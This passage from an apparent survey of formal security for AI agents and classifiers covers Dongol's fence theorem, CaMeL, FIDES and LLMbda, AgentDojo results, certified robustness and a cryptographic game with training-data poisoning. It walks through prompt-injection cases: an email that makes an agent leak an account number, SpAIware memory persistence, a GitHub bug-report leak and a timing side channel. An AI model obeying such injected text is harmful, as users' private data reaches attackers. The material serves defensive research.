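2. It reads the attacker's email, which contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site, with the account number in the address.
3. The model obeys, and the attacker's server receives the number.
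4. The agent writes the summary.

The plan never fetches anything, so the reference agent reveals nothing, and the agent is not relatively secure. In Fenced Summariser, the monitor withdraws the fetch tool as part of letting the email in, which Dongol calls a fence. The model can still request the page at step 3, but the monitor refuses, and the attacker sees nothing.

If the plan has to withdraw the tool in a step of its own, called a lock, the timing matters. Dongol compares three plans for an agent that can send messages:

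- Late Fence reads the email, then a secret, then locks. An injected message can carry the secret out before the lock.
- Middle Fence reads the email, locks, then reads the secret. That secret is safe, but an injected message can still reveal whatever was in the agent's memory at the start.
- Early Fence locks before it reads the email, which leaves the attacker no opening.

The fence theorem generalises Fenced Summariser. Let R be the set of tools that the monitor withdraws. An agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if all of these hold:

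- the monitor withdraws every tool in R at the first read of untrusted content, and no trusted input gives any of them back;
- every injected instruction calls a tool in R;
- each injection is a single call;
- the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance;
- the run is finite;
- the attacker is event-level.

The event-level definition also compares two runs only if the same number of messages reaches the attacker between one read and the next. If an injection makes the agent send an extra message for one secret and not for another, the attacker can tell the secrets apart by counting messages, but the event-level definition doesn't treat this as a leak.

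The proof uses the fact that, after the first untrusted read, the monitor refuses every injected call without changing its own state. Each injection therefore only delays the plan by one step. The reference agent can wait during that step and then do exactly what the real agent does next, so both send the same messages in the same order. This argument also proves the stricter, uniform version of relative security.

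An assistant that handles one email after another needs its tools back for each new task, which the theorem doesn't allow. Returning them while the old email is still in the model's context causes a leak. Dongol solves this by returning them only at the start of a fresh session, when the context is empty. The theorem still holds for such endless loops if the model cannot keep following injected instructions forever. It also extends to an attacker who sees timing, if the order of the plan's steps doesn't depend on the secrets.

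The software around the model has to meet seven assumptions as well. A trusted interpreter must run the plan, so that the model cannot skip steps. All calls and reads must go through the monitor one at a time, and content may enter the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read. Refusals must have no effect the attacker can see, and the monitor's state and the agent's internal steps must also be hidden from the attacker. A fresh session must erase everything the model retains from untrusted content. The attacker must be unable to write to trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations doesn't count as trusted.

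Deployed systems have broken these assumptions. In the SpAIware attack of 2024, a web page could make ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. ChatGPT then loaded that instruction into every later conversation, so starting a new session did not remove the attacker's text. In Dongol's model of the attack, the guarantee holds again if the monitor treats the memory as untrusted content.

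Sending everything through one monitor is also hard, because a request may pass through several programs. Zheng and Yang (2026), who also assume a hostile model, describe in *CONTINUITY* a gateway that approves a payment to a merchant's nickname. A faulty adapter then replaces the nickname with the attacker's account number and signs the result. The signature is valid and the payment tool is permitted, so the request passes a later check of those two things. In their simulations, a design that verified each such change stopped all 2,560 attacks, while the best of the incomplete designs let 65.6% through. They built the test faults around the conditions their design enforces, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the program works as intended.

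### Approvals, and a leak through timing

A fence doesn't work for an agent that must send something after reading an email. The monitor could instead let Alice approve each message. If her approval covers the tool, it permits the next message whatever it contains, so an injection can use the approval before Alice's reply is sent. The agent then sends private data to the attacker, and the monitor refuses Alice's reply because the approval has already been used.

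In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact text. Suppose the private data is s, Alice has approved the reply v, and an injection tells the agent to send s just before the plan sends v. There are two cases:

- If s ≠ v, the monitor refuses the injected message, and the planned reply goes out at its usual step.
- If s = v, the monitor allows the injected message and refuses the planned one, because the approval is spent.

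The attacker receives one message containing v in both cases, so the agent is relatively secure at the event level. But when s = v, the message arrives one step early. An attacker who can measure this learns whether the private data equals Alice's reply, something the reference agent never reveals. The leak is small, and the attacker would have to get Alice to approve a text for each guess. Still, the same agent, monitor and injection can pass or fail depending on whether the attacker has a clock.

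### The 25 verdicts

Dongol worked through 25 small agents of this kind. Ten are secure, nine leak, and for the other six the answer depends on the assumptions:

| Agent | Secure if | Leaks if |
|---|---|---|
| Call Approval | the attacker sees only contents and order | the attacker also sees timing |
| Tagged Dual LLM | refused requests stay hidden | the attacker sees refused requests with their contents |
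| Permission Probe | refusals stay hidden | the attacker sees which tool the monitor refused |
| Poisoned Variable | the monitor's sandbox discards an injected program's changes to memory | the changes persist |
| Conditional Fetch | the attacker cannot see which page the agent reads | the attacker runs the pages' servers |
| Spotlit Summariser | the model respects the marking | the attacker chooses how the model behaves |

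Some of the ten passes are narrow because a plain verdict of "secure" covers only the attack that Dongol modelled. In Allow-List, the monitor lets the agent fetch a single newsletter address, and the agent is secure against the two injected emails in the case study. But a different email could tell the agent to fetch the newsletter only if the secret is 0, and a step-level attacker would then learn whether the secret is 0.

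Oddly, relative security also allows an agent to fail because a permission was taken away. Suppose the plan sometimes emails a secret to an outsider by design, and an injection makes the agent reveal the same secret through a web request. The agent passes, because the reference agent leaks the secret too. If the monitor now blocks email, the reference agent no longer leaks, and the real agent fails although it reveals nothing new. A verdict therefore applies to one combination of plan and monitor and is weak evidence about similar ones.

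Dongol proved the theorems and all the verdicts in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof, writing about 31,600 lines with Claude's help. The proofs do not show that a deployed agent fits the definitions.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two working designs also treat the model as untrusted. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a program to carry out the task. A quarantined model reads untrusted content when the program calls it, but it has no tools and can only return values. Security engineers call this division privilege separation.

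The separation stops an email from adding a tool call, but a false value from the email can still end up in a call that the program already makes. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels every value. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out the simplest scheme, in which each value is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. A value computed from several others is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and secret if any of them is secret. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay an invoice from the inbox, the quarantined model extracts the account number and the interpreter labels it untrusted. A policy that accepts only trusted account numbers then blocks the payment, even if the invoice is genuine.

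FIDES, which Microsoft researchers presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), uses similar labels with a planner that works step by step. It can hide untrusted results to keep them out of the planner's context. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework in May. Dongol's Fenced Summariser is a simple case of a FIDES policy, with one label for the model's whole context.

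Labels can miss information that a program reveals through its decisions. In Dongol's Tagged Branch, the program queries the quarantined model and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both digits are public constants, so they pass the label check. But if the quarantined model has access to Alice's notes, an injection can make its answer depend on them, and the attacker learns something about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this leak, but Dongol did not model it.

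*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a related flaw in CaMeL's interpreter. When a program changes a variable inside a branch that depends on a secret, CaMeL updates the variable's label only if the program takes that branch. If the program skips the branch, the unchanged variable reveals the secret but still carries the label "public". CaMeL also reruns failed programs from outside the interpreter, where no labels apply, and an attacker could use the reruns to extract a secret one bit at a time. CaMeL has no soundness theorem that would rule out such flaws, and the one for FIDES covers only a single fixed agent loop.

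Garby and colleagues responded with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a language model writes during the run, and checked the proof in Lean, another proof assistant. The theorem also covers models that answer at random. Unless a program deliberately relabels data, even a completely compromised model can do only what the tools' policies permit.

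### The cost in completed tasks

Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure, so usefulness has to be measured separately. Fences can block useful actions. In a reported attack on agents connected to GitHub, a malicious bug report made the agent publish private data in a pull request, a proposed change to a public project. Dongol's fence would stop this by refusing pull requests after the agent has read a bug report, but the user may have wanted a pull request that fixes the bug.

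Most measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings. It pairs the tasks with planted injections to make 629 attack cases. CaMeL's first results looked cheap. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite 77% of tasks completed under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent. Newer tests, by *SecureClaw* (2026), *Kairos* (2026) and Garby and colleagues, give much lower figures:

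| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) | 195 of 629 (31%) |
| *Kairos*, one model | 0.2% | 38% | 41% |
| *Kairos*, another model | 0.4% | 40% | 37% |
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 70 of 233 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 96 of 135 (71%) |

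In the last two rows, from the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, the policy checks appear to reduce task completion more than separating the two models does. Separation alone stopped 239 of 240 attacks. In about two thirds of the pairings of task and attack, a program written for the user's task would never contain a call that the attack could use. Adding the policies cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped one more attack. These results probably understate the policies' value, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and the policies, rather than the separation, protect against someone who tailors an attack to the program.

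*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports only a modest loss of usefulness for FIDES on AgentDojo. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted FIDES and CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The FIDES version completed 33% of 60 tasks at the first attempt and 67% within five attempts. Its overhead in text processed was 29.6 times the undefended agent's usage, compared with 1.88 times for the CaMeL version. The FIDES version has the higher overhead because it calls the planner again with the full history at every step.

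Some of the lost usefulness seems recoverable. Garby and colleagues built a banking agent in LLMbda that completed 36 of 48 runs with its checks on, about twice as many as CaMeL. Its planner may endorse certain values (relabel them from untrusted to trusted), but it must choose them before it reads any untrusted content. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. The comparison somewhat favours the new agent, which enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. With another model and endorsement switched off, the agent still completed 30 of 48 runs.

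Another option is to check less. Progent, a monitor that applies rules to the names and arguments of tool calls, doesn't change how the agent normally works. In the *SecureClaw* test, it completed 59 of 97 tasks and let 24 of 629 attacks through. In the *Kairos* tests, it completed about 80% of tasks, but 5% to 12% of attacks succeeded. Nobody has yet shown a design that resists attacks as well as CaMeL and is as useful as an undefended agent across the whole benchmark.

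### An attacker who knows the monitor

These tests all use injections from a fixed collection. Defences inside the model looked strong on such tests too, until researchers who knew how the defences worked attacked them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues asked whether the same would happen to defences outside the model, and ran an experiment on Progent.

Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. Progent relies on a language model to write its rules and to update them as the agent works. The adaptive attack exploited this by describing the malicious action as a routine step that already had permission, in the hope that the rule-writing model would allow it. Averages over three runs were:

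| | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its polite wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the result may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. In the office setting, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so only the other two settings could show a difference. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds such security tools, though they are frank about the experiment's limits. They did not test CaMeL or FIDES, automatically optimised attack texts, or an attack that uses only permitted actions.

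The permitted-actions attack would be the most informative. If a theorem already assumes that the attacker controls the model, evidence that the model is hard to fool adds little. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore inserts the attacker's tool call directly, instead of trying to persuade the model to make it, and measures what the surrounding software does with the call. This is a fairer test of a runtime monitor because the result doesn't depend on how well someone writes prompt injections.

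### Tasks that must act on untrusted content

Separation works best when the plan doesn't depend on what the untrusted content contains. Many ordinary requests do depend on it. To carry out "read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar", an agent has to let a stranger's words affect what it does. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for such defences. AgentDojo may understate the problem. *ARGUS* (2026) introduces a separate benchmark of 40 tasks whose instructions deliberately leave out details, so the agent has to find them in the content before it can act.

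A partial answer is to restrict the form of the information that the quarantined model can pass to the privileged one. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. Its shopping agent reduces each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. A bug-fixing agent receives details such as the file name, line number and type of bug. None of these can hold an instruction, and attack success fell to zero in all three case studies.

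The scores can still be false, because a dishonest seller can write a review that earns two tens. Jacob and colleagues exclude such misleading content from their threat model. The restriction does limit the attacker's influence, since two scores from 0 to 10 have 121 combinations and each review therefore conveys less than seven bits. Whether that is harmless depends on how the agent uses the scores, and in Tagged Branch a single bit was enough to cause harm.

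The other common answer is to ask the user. Both CaMeL and Garby and colleagues' agent have trouble when asked to pay a bill using the details in a file, because the recipient has to come from the file. Only the user, or someone else who knows what should be on the bill, can tell a genuine account number from the attacker's. But people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. Microsoft proposes asking the user only when it matters, for instance when an action might reveal information to someone who could not see it before.

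Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent were of this kind, with a malicious payment request replacing the expected file. Labels cannot stop such attacks unless they block every payment based on a file. They also work only if someone has assigned them correctly. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) notes that insiders and mislabelled sources still make it necessary to judge the content itself, which means relying on a classifier again.

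### What the fence theorem leaves out

Relative security concerns only what the attacker learns. An injection that makes the agent delete Alice's files may reveal nothing to the attacker, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The gap is smaller in practice, because a monitor that has withdrawn the delete tool blocks the call whatever its purpose. Garby and colleagues' theorem covers such hijacking more directly. Untrusted content cannot influence any value that keeps the label "trusted" unless there is endorsement. A policy can require that label for every dangerous call.

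Agents without a fixed plan are a more serious omission. Many agents let the model choose each call after seeing the result of the last one, so a reference agent has no plan to follow. Monitors can still protect these agents. Garby and colleagues cite TACIT, which has no separate planner and uses a programming language's type checker to keep secret data away from unauthorised tools. It resisted attack in all but one of 1,926 trials on AgentDojo, although no machine-checked theorem covers the whole system.

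The theorem also excludes multi-agent systems, where one agent's output becomes another's input. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to this case and tests it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Getting reasonable results required adding a full description of what every tool returns, because the privileged model writes its program before it sees any output.

Dongol's theorem contains no probabilities because the attacker's choices replace the model's randomness. This is a cautious simplification, but the fixed schedule makes the attacker weaker than "control of the model" suggests. The theorem doesn't apply to a model whose obedience depends on a secret or on the monitor's last refusal. A real model may well have the secret and the injected text in its context at the same time, and nothing makes its behavior independent of either. Dongol leaves this case to future work.

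## Limiting the attacker to certain changes of the input

A runtime monitor works by refusing dangerous tool calls, so it can't protect a spam filter or an image classifier, where the attacker only wants a wrong answer. Researchers who study such models usually assume that the attacker starts from an ordinary input, such as a photo or a film review, and may apply only certain changes to it. The defender then tries to prove that no permitted change alters the model's answer. Unlike proofs about monitors, such a proof covers the learned component itself.

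### The norm ball

To a classifier, an image x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The attacker adds a change δ, which must satisfy

‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_n|^p)^(1/p).

The images x + δ that meet this condition form a norm ball of radius ε around x. For p = 2, the norm is straight-line distance. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the largest change to any single number. If y is the correct label, the attacker looks for the image x + δ in the ball that maximises loss(x + δ, y), which measures how badly the model does on that image.

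For example, a common limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photos, is ε = 36/255 with p = 2. Each photo consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker can change one number by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or change every number by about two thirds of a step.

The restriction applies only to δ itself. The attacker may know every parameter of the model and search for δ for as long as it likes, so its capability class contains every algorithm.

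Defenders at first tested their models by running attacks on them, but passing such a test shows only that those particular attacks failed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 published defences that later work had shown to be weaker than reported. This record led researchers to look for guarantees that cover every point in the ball.

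### A certificate from one run of the model

A certificate is a distance from an input within which the model's answer provably stays the same. Finding the largest such distance is impractical for big networks, because deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for a common type of network. Most methods therefore compute a distance that is provably safe but may be shorter than the largest one.

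Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain a method that needs only one run of the model. Let F(x) be the list of scores that the network gives to the possible labels. The method works as follows for p = 2:

1. The designer builds the network so that ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′, with a known number L, called a Lipschitz constant. For a chain of layers, L is at most the product of the layers' own constants. If no layer ever increases distances, L = 1 will do.
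2. The program runs the network on x and computes the margin m, the highest score minus the second highest.
3. A change δ moves the list of scores by at most L‖δ‖. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount t. The list then moves by √2 t and the gap shrinks by 2t, so the gap can shrink by at most √2 L‖δ‖.
4. The label therefore cannot change while ‖δ‖ < m/(√2 L).

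Suppose L = 1 and the network scores a photo 0.7 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", its second choice. The certificate is 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. This is larger than the ball's radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, so no attacker limited to that ball can change the answer.

A large margin is weak evidence of robustness if L is unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a photo, but a change of about 0.07 to the photo was enough to reduce the margin to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same photo.

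The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reported some of the best results so far, with networks of up to two billion parameters:

| Test images | Radius ε | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
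| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

ImageNet is a much harder collection of photos, and Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the two radii tested on it. The CIFAR-10 network also learned from artificially generated images. Certified networks have improved, but those for ImageNet misclassify at least 43% of photos even without an attack.

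Randomised smoothing is the main alternative. The defender runs a classifier on many copies of the input with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two leading labels have probabilities p_A and p_B, the answer is stable within a distance of

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.64. Smoothing works with any classifier, but each answer takes many runs. Because the defender has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a speed-up of nearly ten times.

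Both methods are hard to apply to language models. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network with certificates as large as those of older image networks. Smoothing with small numerical noise doesn't suit text either, because a word such as "not" can't be changed by a small amount.

Certificates also depend on the correctness of the program that computes them. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one published certifier uncovered serious flaws. In one demonstration, the certifier approved 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius where adversarial examples were common. A standard shortcut for estimating L is one general danger, because it approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early gives an L that is too small, and dividing by that L gives a radius that is too large.

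### Lists of edits

For text, researchers usually list the permitted edits. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) studied a model that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Each word xᵢ of a review x has a set S(x, i) that contains the word itself and some similar words. The attacker may replace each xᵢ with any word from S(x, i).

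Such sets quickly become enormous. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four synonyms, there are five choices per word, including the original, and 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, possible sentences. A computer that tested a million of them per second would need about three years. The reviews in Jia and colleagues' data had a median of 10³¹ permitted versions, and one had 10²⁷¹. Yet these sets exclude any paraphrase that changes the number or order of the words. If the original sentence says that the film held the writer's attention throughout, its set doesn't contain "I was never bored".

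Jia and colleagues covered all of these versions at once with interval bound propagation. In a toy example, a model gives each word one number and scores a two-word review as 2a − b, where a is the first word's number and b is the second's. A positive score means a favourable review. Suppose the review is "good film", and the attacker may replace "good" (2) with "great" (3) or "fine" (1), and "film" (0.5) with "movie" (0).

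1. The program replaces each word with the interval that covers all its options, so a lies between 1 and 3, and b between 0 and 0.5.
2. It computes the lowest possible score from the low end of a and the high end of b, which gives 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The highest possible score is 2 × 3 − 0 = 6.
3. The lowest score is positive, so the model classifies all six versions as favourable.

A real model represents each word by hundreds of numbers and has several layers, and the program carries the intervals through each layer in turn. The computation grows with the size of the model and the length of the text, but not with the number of versions. An interval may contain values that no sentence produces, so the method can fail to certify a robust model, but it never certifies one that isn't robust.

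Jia and colleagues included the intervals in training to keep them narrow. For 74.2% of test reviews, their best model provably classified every permitted version correctly. An automated attack reduced its accuracy only to 75.0%, so the guarantee was almost as strong as it could be. The same attack reduced an ordinarily trained model's accuracy from 89% to 8%.

To get this result, Jia and colleagues had to limit the attacker to one swap per original word. In the earlier work they built on, the attacker swapped one word at a time and could swap the same word again. Jia and colleagues also worked out the effect of unlimited swaps by grouping all words connected by a chain of swaps. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 fell into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". No useful classifier of reviews can treat these as the same word. A Dolev-Yao attacker,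 by contrast, can take any number of steps and still be unable to derive some messages.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, turned such lists into a small language. A specification has the form

{(T₁, δ₁), …, (T_n, δ_n)},

where the attacker may apply the transformation Tᵢ up to δᵢ times. Each transformation has a pattern that determines where it applies and a function that gives the possible replacements. For example, one transformation replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and another swaps two neighbouring vowels. If the attacker may use each once, "This house is nice" has six versions, with "house" or "huose" and any of the three adjectives. The edits may not overlap, so the attacker can't write "pleasant" and then swap its vowels.

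Even a specification that allows only a few small changes can let an attacker cause many errors. Zhang and colleagues tested a model that reads film reviews letter by letter and was right on 77% of unaltered reviews. When the attacker could swap one pair of neighbouring letters and replace one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, the model was right on every permitted version of only 23% of reviews. Their training method raised that share to 48.7%.

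They obtained these figures by trying every version, which soon becomes impossible. Four deletions and one replacement in a text of 300 characters allow more than 20 billion versions. Their interval method handles only edits that keep the text the same length, so they dealt with insertions and deletions by searching for bad cases during training. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method that certifies a text classifier against a given number of edits, including insertions and deletions, in a single run.

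### Attackers who need a working program

Someone who wants to get malware past a detector doesn't care how much the file changes, as long as it still runs and does its job. The detector reads features of the file, such as the number of functions it imports. An attack that finds feature values that would evade the detector may be useless, because there may be no working program with those values.

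Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore define the attacker by the transformations it can apply to the object itself. The attacker applies a sequence T_n ∘ … ∘ T₁ to a program z. The threat model has to specify which transformations are available, what behaviour must survive, how plausible the result must look to a person, and which ordinary clean-up steps, such as removing unused code, it must withstand. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so in practice a set of tests has to be used to check that the required behaviour survives.

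These constraints make an attack harder, but it can still be easy. Adding one feature to a program usually means adding real code, which brings other features with it. Pierazzi and colleagues nevertheless built an automatic attack on Android malware detectors that took a few minutes per app on average. It evaded both a leading detector and a version of it hardened against attacks.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves a guarantee against an attacker who can change a program only with transformations from a set M. P ≤_M P′ means that the attacker can turn program P into P′ by applying transformations from M any number of times. The detector computes features φ(P) and a score f(φ(P)), and flags the program if the score is at least τ. It is robust if the attacker cannot turn a flagged program into an unflagged one.

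Suppose no transformation in M ever lowers a feature, and raising a feature never lowers the score. Then P ≤_M P′ implies

f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ

for every flagged P, so P′ is flagged too. For example, an attacker without the source code can easily add imported functions to a program but has trouble removing them, so a detector can safely count them. The share of imports that come from a particular library would be a bad feature, because the attacker can lower it by adding others.

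This guarantee holds for changes of any size, but only for the transformations in M. If the attacker can replace one system call with an equivalent one, the count of the original call falls and the proof no longer applies. A feature that counts both calls together would repair the proof, but someone has to notice the missing transformation first, as with the dishonest shop in Backes and Schunter's example. Gimenez and colleagues also built a detector that learns such repairs from examples of attacks, but they call it only empirically robust, because the examples may not include everything an attacker can do.

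### Do real attackers make small changes?

The best argument for certification is that it gives a claim anyone can check, and one more precise than most claims about the behaviour of a learned component. The certificate holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet, so a defender doesn't have to guess how clever the attacker is.

Gilmer and colleagues objected that the claim is about the wrong attacker. They sorted attackers by what they must submit and looked for a realistic example of each:

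| What the attacker must submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody could notice | none found |
| A changed version with the same content | an illegal stream of a boxing match that has to evade a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | a disguise that fools a face recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything with a certain content or function | spam or malware |
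| Anything at all | an attempt to unlock a stolen phone |

The norm ball comes closest to the top row, the only row without an example. Viewers of the illegal stream don't mind if the picture is cropped, so that attacker doesn't need to keep the changes small. Many papers justify studying small changes with the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads, but an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

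The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photo by one pixel is hardly visible but usually makes a large change in every norm. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits by altering only the background of each image, leaving the digit easy to read, and the model failed every time. When they instead drew a line across the image at random, they needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

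They also point out that the attacker may not need to change the input. In what they call the test set attack, it submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Defences often make this easier. Jia and colleagues' robust training raised the error rate on unaltered reviews from 11% to 19%, so an attacker that can choose freely among reviews has more misclassified ones to use.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, disagreed with this part of it, arguing that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. A simple recipe that reliably produces errors is dangerous even if those errors are a tiny share of all inputs. The right balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy then depends on how often attackers turn up. In one comparison Goodfellow cites, a defence was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy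 only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers of the assumed kind. Goodfellow's argument seems a good answer to the test set attack, but it doesn't show that such attackers exist.

Another reply is that the norm ball was meant as a toy problem. To measure errors on altered images, researchers need to know the right answers. A very small change almost never alters the right answer, so they can reuse the original label. Goodfellow and others hoped that solutions to the toy problem would carry over to more realistic attackers, but according to Gilmer and colleagues, those solutions had not done so by 2018.

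*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) defends the norm ball on more practical grounds, as a reasonable proxy for how detectable an attack is and how much effort it takes. The paper still concludes that certificates don't yet make a model secure. A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, whether or not it is correct. If an attacker has already altered a photo of a stop sign so that the model confidently reads it as a speed limit, the model can issue a certificate for "speed limit". A classifier that gives every input the same label can certify every answer. Certificates may even help attackers by showing them where not to search, so the paper recommends keeping certificates private.

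Brau and colleagues note that the mathematics doesn't require an attacker, and that stability is useful in other ways, such as keeping errors from growing as one component feeds another. But they also acknowledge that small changes that do damage rarely occur by chance. On security, the critique still looks largely right. A certificate is most valuable where something limits the attacker to the certified changes, which is easier to argue for malware without source code than for photos. Some recent work on malware, such as *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), still uses smoothing to certify a radius in the detector's features, although malware authors don't need to keep their changes small.

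### Comparison with the Dolev-Yao list

Dolev and Yao also listed the operations an attacker may use and proved results about everything the attacker can produce with them. They had a reason to leave out operations such as recovering M from E_B(M) without the key, which would mean breaking the encryption. Nothing comparable stops an attacker from changing an input by more than ε or rewriting a sentence from scratch.

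The lists of permitted changes in this field tend to follow what the defender can prove. Norm balls suit proofs that use Lipschitz constants. Jia and colleagues ruled out repeated swaps because allowing them made the set of permitted reviews hard to define and let the meaning drift. They left insertions and deletions to future work. Zhang and colleagues' interval method needed edits that preserve length. These choices were sensible ways to make progress on a hard problem, but they reflect the proof method more than the limits of any attacker.

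The malware detector is the closest match to the 1983 model. Its list of permitted changes is based on what an attacker can do without source code, and the attacker may apply them without limit. The proofs are also alike, since Dolev and Yao showed that no permitted step destroys balance, and Gimenez and colleagues showed that no permitted step lowers the score.

Certification also needs a starting input with a known right answer. Someone who plants instructions in an email may write the whole email, so there is no original to measure changes from. A defender could start from an innocent email and let the attacker insert any text, but the certificate would have to show that no insertion changes what the agent does. An assistant that adds meetings to a calendar would fail this test, because inserting a genuine meeting request should change what it does.

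## Limiting the attacker's computing power

A certificate for a classifier holds against an attacker with unlimited time, but only for inputs that stay close to an original. Modern cryptography instead limits the attacker's computing time and lets it submit anything. The cryptographic model seems to fit prompt injection better, because someone writing a malicious email has limited computing power but no original text to stay close to.

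A proof about an attacker with limited computing power needs a security game, like the one that defines semantic security for encryption. For an AI system, someone first has to define the game, including what counts as winning and how much computation the attacker may use.

### A security game for AI systems

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, define a single game for classifiers, chatbots and agents. They call any such system an AIOracle and describe it with three kinds of algorithm:

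- GENERATE_DATA extracts a training corpus from "source", the set of all existing information.
- LEARN takes the current model and a corpus, and returns an updated model. It runs for r rounds, such as pre-training and fine-tuning.
- INFER takes a prompt, a context and the finished model, and returns a result.

The context is whatever the application supplies besides the prompt, such as the developer's instructions or the output of a tool. For an agent, the result of INFER is a program. If a user asks for a summary of unread emails, the program fetches them and calls INFER again with their text. An instruction injected into an email could take effect during that second call.

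The predicate φ(prompt, context, result) indicates whether the system did well. It is 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. For example, if an assistant answers "What is my next meeting?" with "the one after your current meeting", the answer is correct but not useful, so φ is 0.

The threat model is a set of flags:

| Flag | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|
| see_model | inspect the model after a given round of training |
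| inject_learn | replace the training corpus in a given round |
| inject_infer | choose the context that goes with the prompt |
| black_box | query the finished model before attacking |

Because the training flags apply to single rounds, a threat model can allow poisoned fine-tuning data but not poisoned pre-training data. Partial knowledge of the model has no flag. The game then runs as follows:

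1. In each round, GENERATE_DATA produces a corpus. The attacker inspects the current model and replaces the corpus if the flags permit, and LEARN updates the model.
2. After the last round, the attacker inspects or queries the model if the flags permit, then chooses a prompt and a context.
3. INFER produces a result.
4. The attacker wins if φ is 0, unless a second predicate, ψ, marks the win as trivial. It would be trivial, for example, to train the model on the claim that elephants can fly and then ask whether they can.

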